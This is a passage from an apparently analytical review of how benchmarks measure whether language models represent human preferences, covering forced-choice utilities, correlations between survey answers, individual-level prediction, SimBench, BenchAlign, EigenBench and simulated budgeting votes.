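Some of these problems affect every multiple-choice test of language models. Balepur and colleagues point out that choosing an answer and producing one are separate skills, and that models are often inconsistent between the two. Users mostly need models to produce answers. Balepur and colleagues estimate that about 7 per cent of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare things. But multiple choice made up 71 per cent of the tasks in the report that introduced GPT-4.

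They also describe "symbol binding" errors, in which a model seems to know the right answer but fails to connect it with the right letter. On an exam, the model loses a mark for this error. A survey has no answer key to reveal it, so a model that favours the trees but returns the letter for the music studio would appear to prefer the studio.

Other faults of multiple-choice exams matter less in surveys, which have no correct answers. For example, exam-writers worry that badly written distractors might let a model guess the correct answer. For both exams and surveys, it remains a concern that published results may leak into training data.

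Balepur and colleagues' proposed remedies only partly apply to survey questions. One is to remove the options, but this still requires a correct answer. Another is to keep the options and have the model explain its choice. The explanation could include favorable reasons for several options or reveal that the model misread one, although explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Scoring the explanations is also difficult.

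### The case for forced choice

Many forced answers together can show a clear pattern, even though any single one may be unreliable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, usually asked ten times, and pooled the answers.

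From the pooled choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)],

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average is one point higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. If the formula also predicts choices that the researchers held back, a single scale of utilities describes the model well.

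The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also explain order effects. When the options were $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always chose option A, whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car in both when it was lowered to $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking A when it has to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B in such cases. Averaging over both orders turns either pattern into a 50/50 split, which made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

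The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, phrasing or option labels. This finding and the results of Khan and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Many choices between pairs of the 500 varied outcomes are easy, such as a parrot or saving a child from a terminal illness, and these keep the overall ranking stable even if close decisions change with the wording. Survey questions about contested issues involve many more close decisions.

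Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. But the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had found a partial connection when they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

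The most disputed result comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons between countries using two answer scales. With four options and no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. With a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that option for every pair. The unequal treatment therefore appeared only when GPT-4o had no way to decline, though this is not an exact replication because the two studies calculated their scores differently.

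The forced answers can still matter, because a model that has to allocate a scarce resource can't always answer "no preference", and a consistent tilt could then affect real people. But the tilt isn't the answer GPT-4o gives when it is free to treat lives equally.

Neutral answers are common in other models too. *How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which values they favoured. The models chose these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded them when ranking each model's values, because a ranking needs a definite order. Each ranking therefore describes only the cases in which the model took a side.

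### Coherent choices may represent nobody

Even if a model's choices are perfectly coherent, they may not match those of any population. A model that always ranks the car-free Langstrasse first, followed by the music studio, the trees and the night buses, has no cycles in its preferences, but its ranking reverses the order of popularity among the 100 residents in the Zurich example. Researchers can measure coherence by comparing the model's answers with each other, without asking anyone what they prefer.

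A model that represents a group can even fail the test of coherence. Suppose three residents rank three projects as follows: buses, trees, studio; trees, studio, buses; and studio, buses, trees. Two of the three prefer buses to trees, two prefer trees to the studio, and two prefer the studio to buses. A model that correctly reported the majority's choice on every pair would give answers that form a cycle, even though each resident's ranking is coherent. Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century.

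The same gap exists when a model speaks for one person. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems in which someone describes their preferences in ordinary language and a model turns the description into numbers for a computer to act on. The study checks whether those numbers could all come from one consistent set of dollar values. Inconsistency shows that something is wrong with the numbers, but the study points out that even consistent numbers may misstate what the person wants.

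Coherence is still useful for comparing a model with people, because choices that changed at random with every prompt would leave no stable pattern to compare. But the comparison also needs human data, and Mazeika and colleagues did not collect any when they tried to give a model more representative preferences.

The researchers trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated "citizen assembly", a group selected to resemble the population. They took ages, occupations, incomes and other details from US census records, randomly assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans, and had a larger Llama model vote as six of these citizens on each question. The census data made the profiles demographically realistic, but every vote came from the larger model. To find out whether the trained model represented Americans, the researchers would have had to ask real Americans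 the same questions.

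## Is it enough to match the percentages on each question?

Survey benchmarks usually score one question at a time. But a person's answers to different questions are connected, and a model can match the percentages on every question without reproducing those connections.

Suppose a city is planning a wide street. Policy 1 would close it to cars, and policy 2 would give cars an extra lane. Half the residents support only policy 1, and the other half support only policy 2. A model that answers the two questions independently, supporting each policy in 50 per cent of runs, has a total variation distance of 0 and an alignment score of 1 on both questions. But if a researcher combined its answers into simulated residents, 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of them would support both policies.

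| Supports | Residents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 only | 50% | 25% |
| Policy 2 only | 50% | 25% |
| Both | 0% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 25% |

Half the simulated residents hold a combination of views that no real resident holds. A candidate who relied on the model and promised both policies would expect a quarter of the city to like both, but nobody would.

The percentages on each question limit how many people can hold both views, but they don't determine the exact share. If a share p of people support one policy and a share q support another, the share who support both can be anything from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q). When p and q are both 50 per cent, that range is 0 to 50 per cent. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, give an example from a 2019 survey of Americans. Given how many people had credit-card debt and how many had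 a car loan, the share with both could have been anywhere from 0 to 40.6 per cent. The actual share was 28.0 per cent, but the answers from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, implied 16.1 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to preferences, although this example is about debts. Some of the error came from the single questions, since Jev's figure for car loans alone was ten percentage points off.

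### Comparing correlations between groups

A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of answers move together. Support for the two street policies has a correlation of −1 among the residents and 0 in the model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) used correlations to test two ways of steering a model towards ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East.

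One way was a persona prompt, which told the model to answer as a member of the group. The other was fine-tuning, or further training, on posts from online forums where members of the group answer questions. For each group, both kinds of model answered each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

The researchers first compared each group's answers with the model's, one question at a time. Then they calculated each group's average answer to every question with an ordered scale. If groups that consider family more important also show more respect for authority, those two questions have a positive correlation. The correlations between every pair of questions form a table called a correlation matrix, and the researchers compared the human matrix with each model's.

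| | Average distance on single questions | Similarity to the human correlation pattern | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 0.198 | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompts | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | – | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | – | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Fine-tuning matched the human percentages on single questions more closely than persona prompts did. Persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing which questions have correlated answers, but the sizes of their correlations were further from the human ones. When the researchers grouped the questions into 12 topics, persona prompts did better on both measures, and the fine-tuned models' similarity to the human pattern fell to −0.018. Both methods were much closer to the shuffled data than to a second sample of real people.

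These results come from a single base model, Phi-3-mini, which is small and dates from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The test can also miss divisions within groups, because the models answered each question separately. No simulated person answered two questions, so the researchers could correlate only group averages. If all ten groups split evenly on both street policies, their averages would be identical and there would be nothing to correlate.

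### Comparing correlations between people

To detect that kind of division, a researcher has to look at which answers come from the same person. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American political surveys, and had the models answer as those people.

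In these surveys, simulated people's opinions were too tightly connected, not too loosely, as the street example might suggest. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and a respondent's party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. The simulated voters rarely disagreed with their party on an issue, which real voters often do. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the largest errors.

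Matching the human percentages on each question did not make the correlations match. On one survey, Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers from two of the models until every question matched the human percentages, but the correlations were still 1.5 and 2.4 times as strong as the human ones. They also drew each answer independently from the percentages for the respondent's party, without using a language model. These answers again matched the human percentages on every question, but their correlations were only about half as strong as the human ones.

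Raising the temperature weakens the correlations by making the answers more random. Real people who were asked the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1 per cent of the time. On one model, people simulated with added randomness or longer life stories switched 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of the time. When Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person a few lasting departures from the party line, the correlations moved closer to the human ones and the simulated people didn't contradict themselves more. The errors were still larger than those between two human samples.

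*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) compares two methods that a benchmark scoring one question at a time would have rated as equal, although one matched combinations of related answers more closely. The first method trained a model on separate answers from a European survey of values. When tested on countries it had not seen, the model had an error of 0.014 for single questions and 0.039 for combinations, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The second method also learned from complete questionnaires. Its error was the same for single questions but only 0.009 for combinations.

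### Each respondent's answer as a personal key

A researcher can test whether a model predicts each person's answer instead of comparing populations. "How much do you trust the government to keep vaccines safe?" has no correct answer, but a prediction of how someone responded can be checked against their recorded answer, so accuracy is a meaningful score again. In the 60/40 example, always giving the majority's answer scored best, but a model given information about each person can do better.

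*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) tested this with data from 340 people who took the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party to predict how strongly the person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence the person had in federal oversight of vaccine safety, on a three-point scale. The study used six prompts, which put the person's party first, in the middle or last in the profile and were written either casually or as a formal survey record.

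The researchers measured agreement with individuals by weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − M/D,

where M is the average squared difference between predicted and actual answers, and D is what M would be if the predictions had nothing to do with the answers. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

With the basic prompt, the models scored between 0.14 and 0.43. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for answers on an ordered scale, to the same six facts about each person. It scored 0.34 on vaccine safety and 0.48 on federal oversight, and was clearly better than the language models in four of six comparisons. The ordered logit had an advantage because it was trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions, but its scores still show that the profiles contained information the language models mostly failed to use.

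Changing the prompt raised agreement with individuals in 23 of Huang and Lee's 24 comparisons, although only seven of the gains remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Putting the party first in a formal prompt produced the clearest gains, raising kappa on federal oversight by 0.180 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.134 for Claude.

On federal oversight, the formal style brought the overall distributions of answers from GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini closer to the real one. It moved Claude's further away, increasing the Wasserstein distance by 0.036 on average, even though Claude's kappa rose by 0.046. The increase in distance is small, about a tenth of the original, but Claude's distribution also moved further away under two other formal wordings.

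### How agreement can rise while the match gets worse

Suppose 50 of 100 residents support a policy and 50 oppose it. With one prompt, a model predicts 35 of the supporters and 35 of the opponents correctly. It is right about 70 people, and because its mistakes cancel out, it predicts 50 supporters. With another prompt, it is right about all 50 supporters and 30 of the opponents, or 80 people in total. But it now predicts 70 supporters, so the total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions rises from 0 to 0.2.

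A model can just as easily match the percentages on each question while getting individual people's answers wrong. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that shuffling a model's predictions among the respondents leaves the distribution unchanged but gives each person the prediction made for someone else.

Claude's result is also partly due to how kappa is calculated. Kappa can rise because M falls or because D grows, and D grows when the predictions are more spread out. The formal style slightly increased Claude's squared error on federal oversight, averaged over the three party positions, so Claude's higher kappa did not come from better predictions. The same was true of eight of the 23 gains. Huang and Lee therefore recommend reporting the size of the errors and the spread of the predictions alongside kappa.

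More accurate predictions can also make a simulated population too uniform. The safest guess about a person is the average answer of similar people, and averages vary less than individual answers do. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found this pattern in a survey of Europeans' attitudes to AI. Statistical models trained on the survey predicted individuals best, but their predictions were only about half as spread out as the real answers. Among four language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors on individuals, while GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the distribution of general attitudes.

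Training a model to produce a more realistic spread of answers does not necessarily help it tell people apart. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, fine-tuning widened the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting how a particular person's answer to a particular question would differ from other people's. In all four of their datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

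A personal key is also less reliable than the key to a chemistry test. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked the same people the same questions about four weeks apart. They estimate that 39 per cent of the variation in how people differed from the average was noise that did not persist. Even a model that represented someone's preferences perfectly would therefore get some of that person's recorded answers wrong.

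### Errors that fall on one group

On vaccine safety, all three models in Huang and Lee's study were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, Gemini's by 1.23 and 0.58, and GPT-5.4-mini's by 0.86 and 0.61.

Claude predicted that 34 per cent of all respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4 per cent did. It probably exaggerated Republicans' scepticism, which would fit the finding by Bang and colleagues that models rely too heavily on party. GPT-5.4-mini made the opposite mistake and predicted that everyone would agree. The models also almost never chose "neither agree nor disagree", which a quarter of respondents chose. The study covers only two questions and 340 people, who were not weighted to represent the country, so other topics may produce different errors.

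### What a survey benchmark should report

A model that predicted every person's answers correctly would also get the percentages, correlations and subgroups right. Real models fall well short of this, and a gain on one of these measures may not carry over to the others. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue against combining such measures into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the total could hide a failure that matters for a particular use. A benchmark should report all four separately so that users can look at the ones they need.

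| Use | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a vote on one proposal | The percentages on that question |
| Estimating support for a package of policies | Which answers come from the same people |
| Checking whether a model misrepresents a minority | The answers of that group, scored separately |
| Filling in a person's missing answer | That person's own answer |

Each result also needs something to compare it with. For percentages and correlations, a second sample of real people shows how good a score could be. For results about individuals, the benchmark should compare them with those of a simple statistical model and, where possible, with the same people's answers on another day.

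In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced SSDataBench, a benchmark that scores the connections between pairs of answers and the order of events in people's lives, as well as answers to single questions. They found that models tend to reduce a varied population to a few simplified types.

Group decisions depend on these connections too. In Circleville, the imaginary city where residents vote only for projects in their own district, a model could match every project's vote total while spreading each simulated resident's votes across all four districts. If the city then spent its whole budget in Northside, most simulated residents might have a project they voted for funded, but real residents of the other districts would have none.

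## Do models that do well on answer-key tests also represent people better?

Accuracy can't measure representativeness, but it might still predict it, just as taller children in a primary school usually read better because most of them are older. Such a prediction would be useful because answer-key scores already exist for nearly every language model, while collecting people's answers is slow and expensive. If the scores predicted representativeness well enough, a developer choosing between two models could take the one with the higher score and skip the survey.

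### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, put 20 datasets of human answers into one multiple-choice format. The datasets include opinion surveys from several continents, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, the model has to match the distribution of participants' answers. The benchmark has two parts, with 7,167 questions about a dataset's participants as a whole and 6,343 cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

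Some of the questions do have correct answers. One asks which pair of words is related in the same way as "letter" and "word". Even on these questions, the model has to predict how many people chose each option, including the wrong ones.

The score compares the model with an even spread over the options:

S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)],

where TV is the total variation distance, P the people's distribution, Q the model's and U the even spread. The Zurich residents' split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent is 0.2 away from an even spread. A model that predicted 35, 30, 20 and 15 would be 0.05 away and score 75. A model that gave the buses 100 per cent would be 0.6 away and score −200. In practice, the researchers divide by the average of TV(P, U) over the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people split evenly and the denominator is 0.

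Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score of the 45 models, 40.80, which means its error was about two fifths smaller than that of an even spread across the possible answers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Thirty-four models scored below 20, and ten of those scored below zero, which means an even spread would have been closer to people's answers. The best models did well on opinion surveys and very badly on jokes, conspiracy theories and a questionnaire about manipulating others.

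Hu and colleagues then compared SimBench scores with scores on five other tests, using eight models for which they could find reliable results. The last column of the table gives the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation based on eight cases.

| Test | What it tests | Correlation with SimBench | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.94 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
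| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two replies | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.88 |

Scores on MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, correlate very strongly (0.94) with how well models simulate people. The researchers suggest that simulating people depends on broad knowledge, which would explain why the mathematics test predicts it less well. The intervals for the five tests overlap so much that their order is uncertain, but even the low end of MMLU-Pro's interval is a fairly strong correlation.

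Longer reasoning usually raises models' scores on mathematics tests, but it hardly changed their SimBench scores. With more reasoning, o4-mini's score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5.

### Instruction tuning helps where people agree

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. They grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers, from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even spread). Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew (correlation −0.942) and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8.

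On a two-option question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The Zurich split has an entropy of 0.92, which is in the range where tuning did harm. Individual questions follow the pattern much less closely than the grouped averages do. A regression on individual questions that also accounted for model and dataset explained only 17 per cent of the variation in distance.

The researchers' explanation starts from two training goals. A model first learns to predict text, which amounts to minimizing

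D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is how often people write something and q is the probability the model gives it. If the text consisted of the Zurich residents' answers, a model that gave the buses 100 per cent would have an infinite penalty, because it would have ruled out answers that 60 residents gave. Later training often rewards the replies that raters prefer. That amounts to minimizing D(q‖σ), where σ is the distribution the training aims for and the model's own probabilities now come first. If σ were the residents' split, a model that always chose the buses would have a penalty of only log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Leaving out the less common answers has become much cheaper.

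This can't be the whole explanation, because both penalties are 0 when the model matches its target exactly, and a model could easily learn four percentages. The target must also have changed. In the standard form of this training, the target σ is proportional to each answer's earlier probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how far the model may move. Suppose the earlier split was 40, 30, 20 and 10, the buses have a reward of 1, the other projects have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The buses then make up 83 per cent of the target, so a model that matched it exactly would no longer match the residents.

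Tuning still raised the average SimBench score by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues estimate that the narrower spread of answers lowered the score by 1.74 points and that the other effects of tuning raised it by 6.46, probably because tuned models follow instructions better.

### Did the tuning or the question change the score?

In these comparisons, Hu and colleagues read the untuned models' answers from their token probabilities but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. When they used token probabilities for tuned models as well, every model they checked did much worse, and many scored far below zero. If the comparisons had used the same method for both, tuning would probably have lowered the average score instead of raising it.

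*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by testing three pairs of models both ways on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew poll. In one test, the model answered each question 100 times in its own words, and a second model sorted the replies into the poll's four options. In the other, the model wrote a percentage for each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the answers of the US public and six groups within it. Spreading the answers evenly across the four options gave a distance of 0.271.

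| Model | Own answers, untuned | Own answers, tuned | Percentages, untuned | Percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Tuning made all three models' own answers much less like the public's. It improved two models' forecasts and slightly worsened the third's. SimBench's comparison is roughly between the first and last columns of figures, where tuning appears to help two models and harm one.

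The tuned models also made the differences between groups about twice as large as in the poll, while the untuned models shrank them to about 70 per cent of their real size. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not sort their questions by how divided people were, so their results can't confirm the correlation of −0.942. But the loss of variety also appeared in free text, so it is not just an artefact of token probabilities.

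*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* supports the link between disagreement among people and poor representation by models. This 2026 study compared how often people and 25 models chose a particular action. Where people split about evenly, many models were nearly 50 percentage points away from them, which is about the largest gap possible for an even split. The gap was much smaller where people agreed. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that always gives the majority's answer is furthest from people when they split evenly. Any training that pushes a model towards a single answer will therefore widen the gap most on divisive questions.

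### Can the correlation guide a choice between models?

Model size may explain why models that do well on exams also tend to score higher on SimBench, just as age explains why taller children in a school tend to read better. Larger models tend to do better on exams, and in the model families that Hu and colleagues tested at several sizes, larger models generally scored higher on SimBench too. Exam scores can still help predict SimBench scores if size affects both. But developers often have to choose between models of similar size, and exam scores may be less useful for that, as height is for predicting who reads well among children of the same age.

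Models of the same size can differ greatly on SimBench. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored −20.5 after the first stage of tuning and 9.4 after the second. Both versions had the same initial training, where a model acquires most of its knowledge, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap.

The correlation also uses each model's average score, which doesn't show which groups the models represent worst. Hu and colleagues tested five leading models on the same questions, once for the general population and once for a specific group. All five did worse on the groups. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. Typical losses are probably smaller, because the researchers picked the questions where groups' answers differed most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher overall score than DeepSeek-V3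 but lost more points on the groups, 3.1 compared with 1.3.

Representing people may not be one general ability that an exam could predict. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) had models stand in for the participants in published experiments and found that each model failed on some tasks that others handled well.

### Models from 2026

The models in SimBench are now old, and current models have much less room to differ on exams. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models both kinds of test. The answer-key part included 124 multiple-choice questions from the International Economics Olympiad. Nine other tasks compared the models' predictions with the distribution of people's choices in economic games, people's answers to a personality questionnaire, or their traits.

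| Model | Economics questions correct | Rank on human distributions | Spread of predictions, as a share of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 1 | 70% |
| Centaur-70B | 37.7% | 2 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.2% | 3 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 9 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 11 | 63% |

Each economics question counts for 0.8 percentage points, so the scores of the four general-purpose models in the table differ by about one question at most. But their ranks on human distributions range from 1 to 11, so an economics score of 95 per cent doesn't help in choosing between them.

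Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers trained further on psychology experiments, came second on human distributions with one of the lowest economics scores. On one task, predicting answers to the personality questionnaire from people's demographic details, the three models with the lowest economics scores came closest to the human distribution. All three had extra training on human behaviour, so this means that training can improve one kind of score while the other stays low, not that knowing less economics helps. However, Centaur scored only 8.5 on SimBench.

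*Posterior Twins* (2026), which presents models for simulating people in business decisions, scored models on the same 226 items in two ways. Five general-purpose models named the most common human answer in 74.2 to 77.0 per cent of cases, a difference of about six items. Their Wasserstein distances from people's answers ranged from 2.59 to 4.19. GPT-5.4 had the smallest distance but ranked fourth at naming the most common answer.

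Simulated answers that vary too little also distort the results of simulated experiments. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had leading general-purpose models simulate participants in social-science experiments, then calculated each experiment's effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If simulated people vary half as much as real people, the effect size is twice as large as it should be, even when the difference between the averages is correct. The general-purpose models' effect sizes were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, compared with 0.22 for Chiron, a model the researchers had trained to reproduce the distribution of human answers. About 90 per cent of Chiron's effects had the same direction as the human ones.

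### Reweighting the answer key

Some exam questions may predict preferences better than others. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used this idea in a method called BenchAlign, which changes how much each question counts. A model's score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where each x is the model's mark on one question and each w is that question's weight. In an ordinary exam, all the weights are equal. BenchAlign learns them from pairs of models. If the target ranking puts model i above model j, the pair contributes a penalty of

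log[1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)],

and the method looks for the weights with the smallest total penalty. The penalty is 0.13 when the preferred model is two points ahead, 0.69 when the two are level and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Questions that the preferred models tend to get right therefore gain weight.

The researchers had results for 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In one experiment, they learned the weights from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and then ranked the larger ones. With equal weights, the exam ranking correlated at 0.33 with a ranking by helpfulness and 0.37 with one by honesty. BenchAlign raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.73. Using only the exam task that best matched the target gave 0.50 and 0.54.

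Equal-weight accuracy was therefore a poor guide to these preferences, even though the individual marks contained useful information. But the target rankings came from reward models that scored replies to a sixth benchmark, not directly from people, and the data behind the honesty rankings were GPT-4's preferences. The choice of reward model also mattered. With a different one for helpfulness, the correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.39. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that reweighting can help only if the exam already has some positive correlation with the preferences.

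Even a perfect result would not show that a model represents a divided population. A ranking by average reward can put a model that delights 60 people and annoys 40 above one that all 100 find acceptable. The method could instead try to predict a ranking of models by how closely their answers match survey responses, which would test more directly whether scores on answer-key tests can predict representativeness.

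BenchAlign also needs a good ranking to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone who already has one may not need a new benchmark. Without knowing which models and questions were most informative, they needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but they found those sets only by trying many sets and checking the results.

### Ranking models without the key

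Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, worked in the opposite direction, using judgements to recover an exam ranking. They designed EigenBench to measure traits such as kindness, on which reasonable judges may disagree. Models compare each other's replies against a written list of criteria, and the method turns the verdicts into a table of trust, where Tᵢⱼ is the share of its trust that judge i gives to model j. Each model's score is

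tⱼ = Σ tᵢTᵢⱼ,

so a judge with a high score has more influence. Suppose model 1 gives 70 per cent of its trust to itself and 30 per cent to model 2, while model 2 gives 40 per cent to model 1 and 60 per cent to itself. The scores are 0.57 and 0.43, compared with 0.55 and 0.45 if both judges counted equally.

The researchers checked the method on 15 models and the 448 science questions in GPQA. The judges saw two models' answers to a question and chose between them without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as ranking them by actual accuracy did. A random ranking would do that well about once in 200,000 tries.

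Chang and colleagues take this result as strong support for using EigenBench on subjective traits. It is good evidence that models can jointly identify which of them are better at science, but that task has a correct answer, and competent judges tend to converge on it for the same reason that voting corrects errors on exams. When models agree about which reply is kinder, it may only be because they share the same leanings. The weighting also relies on the assumption that kinder models are better judges of kindness, and the researchers acknowledge that a similar assumption may fail for other traits, such as plain speaking.

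There is much less evidence about people. Chang and colleagues asked seven volunteers to judge replies for kindness and found that a person's and a model's judgments differed about as much, on average, as two people's did. Seven volunteers are too few to represent a large population, and the comparison covered only kindness. For the Zurich projects, a high EigenBench score would mean that other models rated a model's replies highly, but the residents might not approve of them.

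## How can the representativeness of a group decision be scored?

Zhao and colleagues proposed a benchmark that would take a group's preferences as input and score the resulting decision, with no option marked correct. Some researchers have tried this by comparing the decision with the one people reached themselves. Others have checked it against people's ballots to see whether a sizeable group got nothing it wanted.

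### Comparing a model's decision with the people's

The Zurich experiment by Yang and colleagues is an early instance of the comparison with people. The 180 students and the 180 simulated voters for each model had 60,000 francs to divide among 24 projects, which cost 5,000 or 10,000 francs each. In the main comparison, each voter picked exactly five projects. The researchers ranked the projects by votes, once for the students and once for each model, and measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

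τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose residents rank four projects as buses, trees, studio, car-free street, and a model ranks them as trees, buses, studio, car-free street. Five of the six pairs of projects are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

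They compared individual ballots using Jaccard similarity, the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one. If a student picks the buses, the trees and the studio, and a simulated voter picks the buses, the trees and the car-free street, the ballots share two projects out of four, so the similarity is 0.5.

| Simulated voters | Tau with the students' ranking | Average Jaccard similarity with a student's ballot |
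|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-2 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.12 | 0.21 |

If no projects tie, a tau of 0.39 means that GPT-4 put about 70 per cent of the 276 pairs among the 24 projects in the students' order, and 0.54 means about 77 per cent. The students' own rankings from four kinds of ballot agreed with each other at an average tau of 0.81.

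The individual ballots were much worse. Two ballots that each name five of the 24 projects at random have an average similarity of about 0.13, so LLaMA-2 without personas was hardly better than chance, and GPT-4 was not much better. GPT-4's group ranking was still moderately accurate because many errors cancel out when the votes are added up.

Each persona described one student's home district, preferred types of project and priorities, such as cost. The students had supplied these details in a survey, so the prompt already contained part of what the model had to predict. GPT-4 also relied too heavily on the descriptions. The students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4's simulated voters gave an even larger share.

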